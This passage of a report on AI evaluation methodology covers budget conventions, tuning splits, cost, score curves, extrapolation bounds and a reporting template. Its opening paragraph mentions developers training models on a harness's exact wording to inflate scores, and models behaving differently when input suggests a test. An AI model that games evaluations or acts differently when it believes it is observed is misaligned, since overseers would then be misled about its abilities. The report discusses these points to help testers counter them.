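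Developers could train a model on the exact wording a well-known harness uses to announce the budget. The model would then perform better in that harness than in a product that words the announcement differently. Testers can counter this by varying the wording and keeping the exact limits secret until the test. In safety tests, an announced token limit could also suggest to the model that it is being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which nine countries and the EU work on common methods, warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

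### Each model's best setting, with its cost

The third convention suits evaluators who want to know what each model can do under good conditions. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) advises grading all models the same way but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

Finding the best effort setting requires testing several, because the highest is not reliably the best. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared two effort levels for each of four models and found that the higher one did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. Newer models show similar exceptions. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, reports that GPT-5.5 improved with each step up to high effort but did not improve further at xhigh. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared eight models on four benchmarks and found that models often solved more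 tasks in total at higher effort but could fail some they had solved at lower effort.

Lowering a model's effort setting doesn't reliably reduce the tokens it uses per solved task. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested agents whose usual tools had changed. Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 output tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high. This measure divides the tokens from all runs, including failures, by the number of solved tasks, so a low success rate raises it. Testers should therefore also publish tokens per attempted task.

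A tester who searches for the best setting on the test's own tasks will tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck. NAAIMES recommends using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, that would leave 20 to 30 for the final score, and the 95% interval around a score of 50% would be about 20 points either way. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. For small benchmarks, it seems better to tune on a different set of similar tasks.

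The stated cost can also be misleading. It usually omits the cost of tuning. In one experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, a search for cheaper prompts paid for itself only after about 1,350 tasks. The cost may also come mostly from the harness. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Only $25 of this was spent on developing and submitting the app, so the total overstates the cost of that work by a factor of 40. The other $975 was spent on checking for ten days whether Apple had approved the app, and changes to the harness could have cut the total by a factor of ten.

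### A curve over a shared range

Plotting a curve for each model over the same range of budgets lets readers compare models at the budget that matters to them and see whether the ranking changes. McFadyen and colleagues stress that both ends of the range matter for safety. Results at the high end show what a well-funded group could achieve, and results at the low end show how accessible an ability is to someone with little money.

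Plotting performance against inference budget adds little to the cost of an evaluation, because one long run can supply every point on the curve. Cost is the usual objection, but it comes mainly from large budgets. The caps in one study's main experiment allowed up to 329 billion tokens for six models, although most runs ended well before the cap. Where the harness can check answers, stopping each run at its first success reduces the cost further.

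The table compares the conventions for one model on 100 tasks with five runs per setting, at an assumed average price of $2 per million tokens. The last row assumes that 60% of runs succeed within 1 million tokens.

| Convention | Most tokens the test can use | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| One budget of 1 million tokens | 0.5 billion | $1,000 |
| Announced budgets of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million | 5.55 billion | $11,100 |
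| Best of six effort settings, up to 10 million | 30 billion | $60,000 |
| Curve from single runs of up to 10 million | 5 billion | $10,000 |
| The same curve, with runs that stop at the first success | 2.3 billion | $4,600 |

A curve is harder to game than a single score, because a developer would have to do well at every budget. The main way to game a curve is to choose the range of budgets it covers. In the earlier example, model A's developer would prefer a chart that stops at 1 million tokens, before model B overtakes it. Testers can prevent this by fixing the range, the unit and the scoring rule before they see any results.

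The curve of score against inference budget is the best of the four options for fitting capability to training compute, because it gives the slope as well as the score. Testers who can't run every task at the large budget could run a random subset at that budget and all the tasks at the small one.

### What leaderboards and official guidance ask for now

Some leaderboards already publish much of the data needed to plot score against inference budget. ARC Prize gives a score and a cost for each effort setting, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives accuracy, cost and token use for combinations of model, benchmark and harness. These results come from the developers' own settings, so they aren't at the same budgets across models.

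Official guidance is less demanding. NIST, the US standards agency, opened its draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment from January to March 2026. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NAAIMES builds on that draft and advises evaluators to choose reasoning effort according to the purpose of the test, report it with their results, keep complete logs and record all settings. If evaluators share the logs, later analysts could recover token counts from them.

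NAAIMES's guidance does not cover tests of agents, where inference budgets vary most. For these, it refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST's draft and a protocol from METR. The network also describes it as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice, and testers with limited money have to decide whether to use them.

Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, recognise that risk assessment should cover the computing resources available at inference, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a more specific duty in an appendix. Signatories must draw out a model's abilities well enough to match what potential misusers could do, and one listed example is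 adapting inference compute. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute found flexible token limits in cyber tests and results for the best of five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

These duties would push developers towards larger budgets in safety tests, as Brown also wants, but outsiders still wouldn't learn what the budgets were. The duties also don't specify how large a budget is enough. Suppose a criminal group would spend $10,000 on one attack and the test allows $60 per run, a gap of 2.2 orders of magnitude. If the success rate rises by 5 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending, the test understates the group's chance of success by about 11 points, and by more if success rises faster with spending.

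### Estimating scores beyond the tested range

When the relevant budget is too expensive to test, the way runs ended can put an upper bound on how many more would succeed with it, since a higher cap helps only the runs that used up their tokens. The table applies this to the runs with feedback in the study by McFadyen and colleagues. The last column gives the upper bound by counting the runs that used up their tokens as successes.

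| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped after repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens | Highest possible score with a larger cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |

So an unlimited budget could have added at most 5 points on FrontierMath if nothing else about the test changed. A harness that kept models from repeating themselves might have added more. Any tester who records why runs ended can calculate this bound without assuming anything about the shape of the curve.

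Extrapolating the curve itself is riskier. The AIME scores of R1-32B in the study by Zhou and colleagues show that a straight line can predict scores that are too low or too high. From 500 to 2,000 tokens, the model gained 4.8 points per doubling, which predicts 47.4% at 8,000 tokens, but it scored 53.8%. From 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, it gained 8.7 points, which predicts 63.9% at 16,000, but it scored 54.9%. The first forecast used gains from before the steep part of the S-curve, and the second used gains from the middle of it. For tasks such as AISI's simulated network attack, which no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens, success rates at small budgets are all zero, so there is no slope to extrapolate.

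For repeated attempts, the limits of extrapolation are known more exactly. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that results from n attempts per problem generally determine the share of problems solved within k attempts only for k up to n. For larger k, different mixes of easy and hard problems can produce the same results at n attempts but different results at k. For example, a problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 86% chance of being solved within 1,000 attempts but only a 3% chance within 16, so in a 16-attempt test it looks much like an impossible problem. Adding more problems doesn't remove the ambiguity, but making more attempts at each one reduces it.

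The simplest of their bounds uses only q, the share of problems with no success in n attempts. The share still unsolved after k attempts, R(k), then satisfies

q^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ q

If 20% of problems remain unsolved after 16 attempts, between 4% and 20% will remain unsolved after 32. The figure will be 20% if all the unsolved problems are impossible, and 4% if all problems in the test are equally hard.

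Using all the counts gives narrower ranges. Singh and Singh calculated these ranges from the published data of *Large Language Monkeys* for four combinations of model and benchmark. With 16 attempts, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts was from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the combination. With 64 attempts, the range for the two MATH combinations shrank to about 3%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so results from a real test with about 100 problems would be less certain.

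They also tested a common forecasting method, which assumes that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. It somewhat overstated failure in three cases. In the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, it understated failure by a factor of at least 85. But the true failure rate there was only about 0.2%, because nearly all the remaining failure came from one problem out of 127, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. The forecast score was therefore off by about 0.2 points, which would matter only to someone who needs near-perfect reliability.

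Methods that assume a distribution, including that of Schaeffer and colleagues, may still forecast well, but the tester should check them on held-out data. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes a suitable design for runs in which an agent gradually improves a score. The forecaster sees the first 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of a run and predicts the best score at later stages. The paper measures the forecaster's skill against a baseline that assumes no further improvement. Runs that don't improve further have to be judged separately, because the comparison would divide by zero. For inference budgets, those runs are the plateaus, where a forecaster that always predicted more progress would do badly.

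A report should keep measured scores, bounds and forecasts separate, as Singh and Singh recommend. For each forecast, it should state the assumed curve and that curve's error in a back-test that extrapolates about as far. A method that works from 1 million to 2 million tokens may not work from 1 million to 100 million.

### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for an invented model. The first part describes the test.

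| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version of 1 November 2026, high effort |
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including reinforcement learning (developer's figure) |
| Tasks and runs | 100 tasks with automatic checks, five runs each |
| Budget | Total tokens per run, including history the model rereads; the model doesn't know the limit |
| Method | One run of up to 10 million tokens, scored at three points |
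| Answers | Unlimited submissions without feedback; the latest one counts |
| Harness | Version 1.3, command line without internet access, compaction at 130,000 tokens |
| Computation outside the count | Programs of up to 20 minutes each; no second model |
| Tuning | Settings chosen on 30 other tasks, for $400 |
| Prices per million tokens | $2 for new input, $0.20 for cached input, $10 for output |

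The second part gives the results, with averages per run.

| | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, with 95% interval | 31% ± 8 | 47% ± 9 | 56% ± 9 |
| Gain over the previous budget (points) | – | 16 ± 6 | 9 ± 5 |
| Slope over the last doubling (points per tenfold increase) | 13 | 15 | 5 |
| Score if any correct submission counts | 34% | 52% | 63% |
| Tokens used | 92,000 | 542,000 | 1.8 million |
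| New input tokens | 20,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 60,000 | 442,000 | 1.55 million |
| Output tokens | 12,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost | $0.17 | $0.61 | $1.61 |
| Runs that reached the limit | 80% | 35% | 8% |

The gains have narrower intervals than the scores because the same tasks were used for both budgets. At the largest budget, the model's score was still rising by 5 points per tenfold increase. But only 8% of runs reached the limit, so a larger limit could raise the score to 64% at most. The separate token counts let a reader recalculate the cost when prices change.

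The template also shows why a report needs both the limit and actual use. Between the last two columns, the limit rises tenfold and the score rises by 9 points, but actual use rises only 3.3-fold because most runs stop early. The slope is therefore 9 points per tenfold increase in the limit, but 17 points per tenfold increase in tokens used. An analyst who combined one tester's limits with another's token counts would find a difference between models where there may be none.
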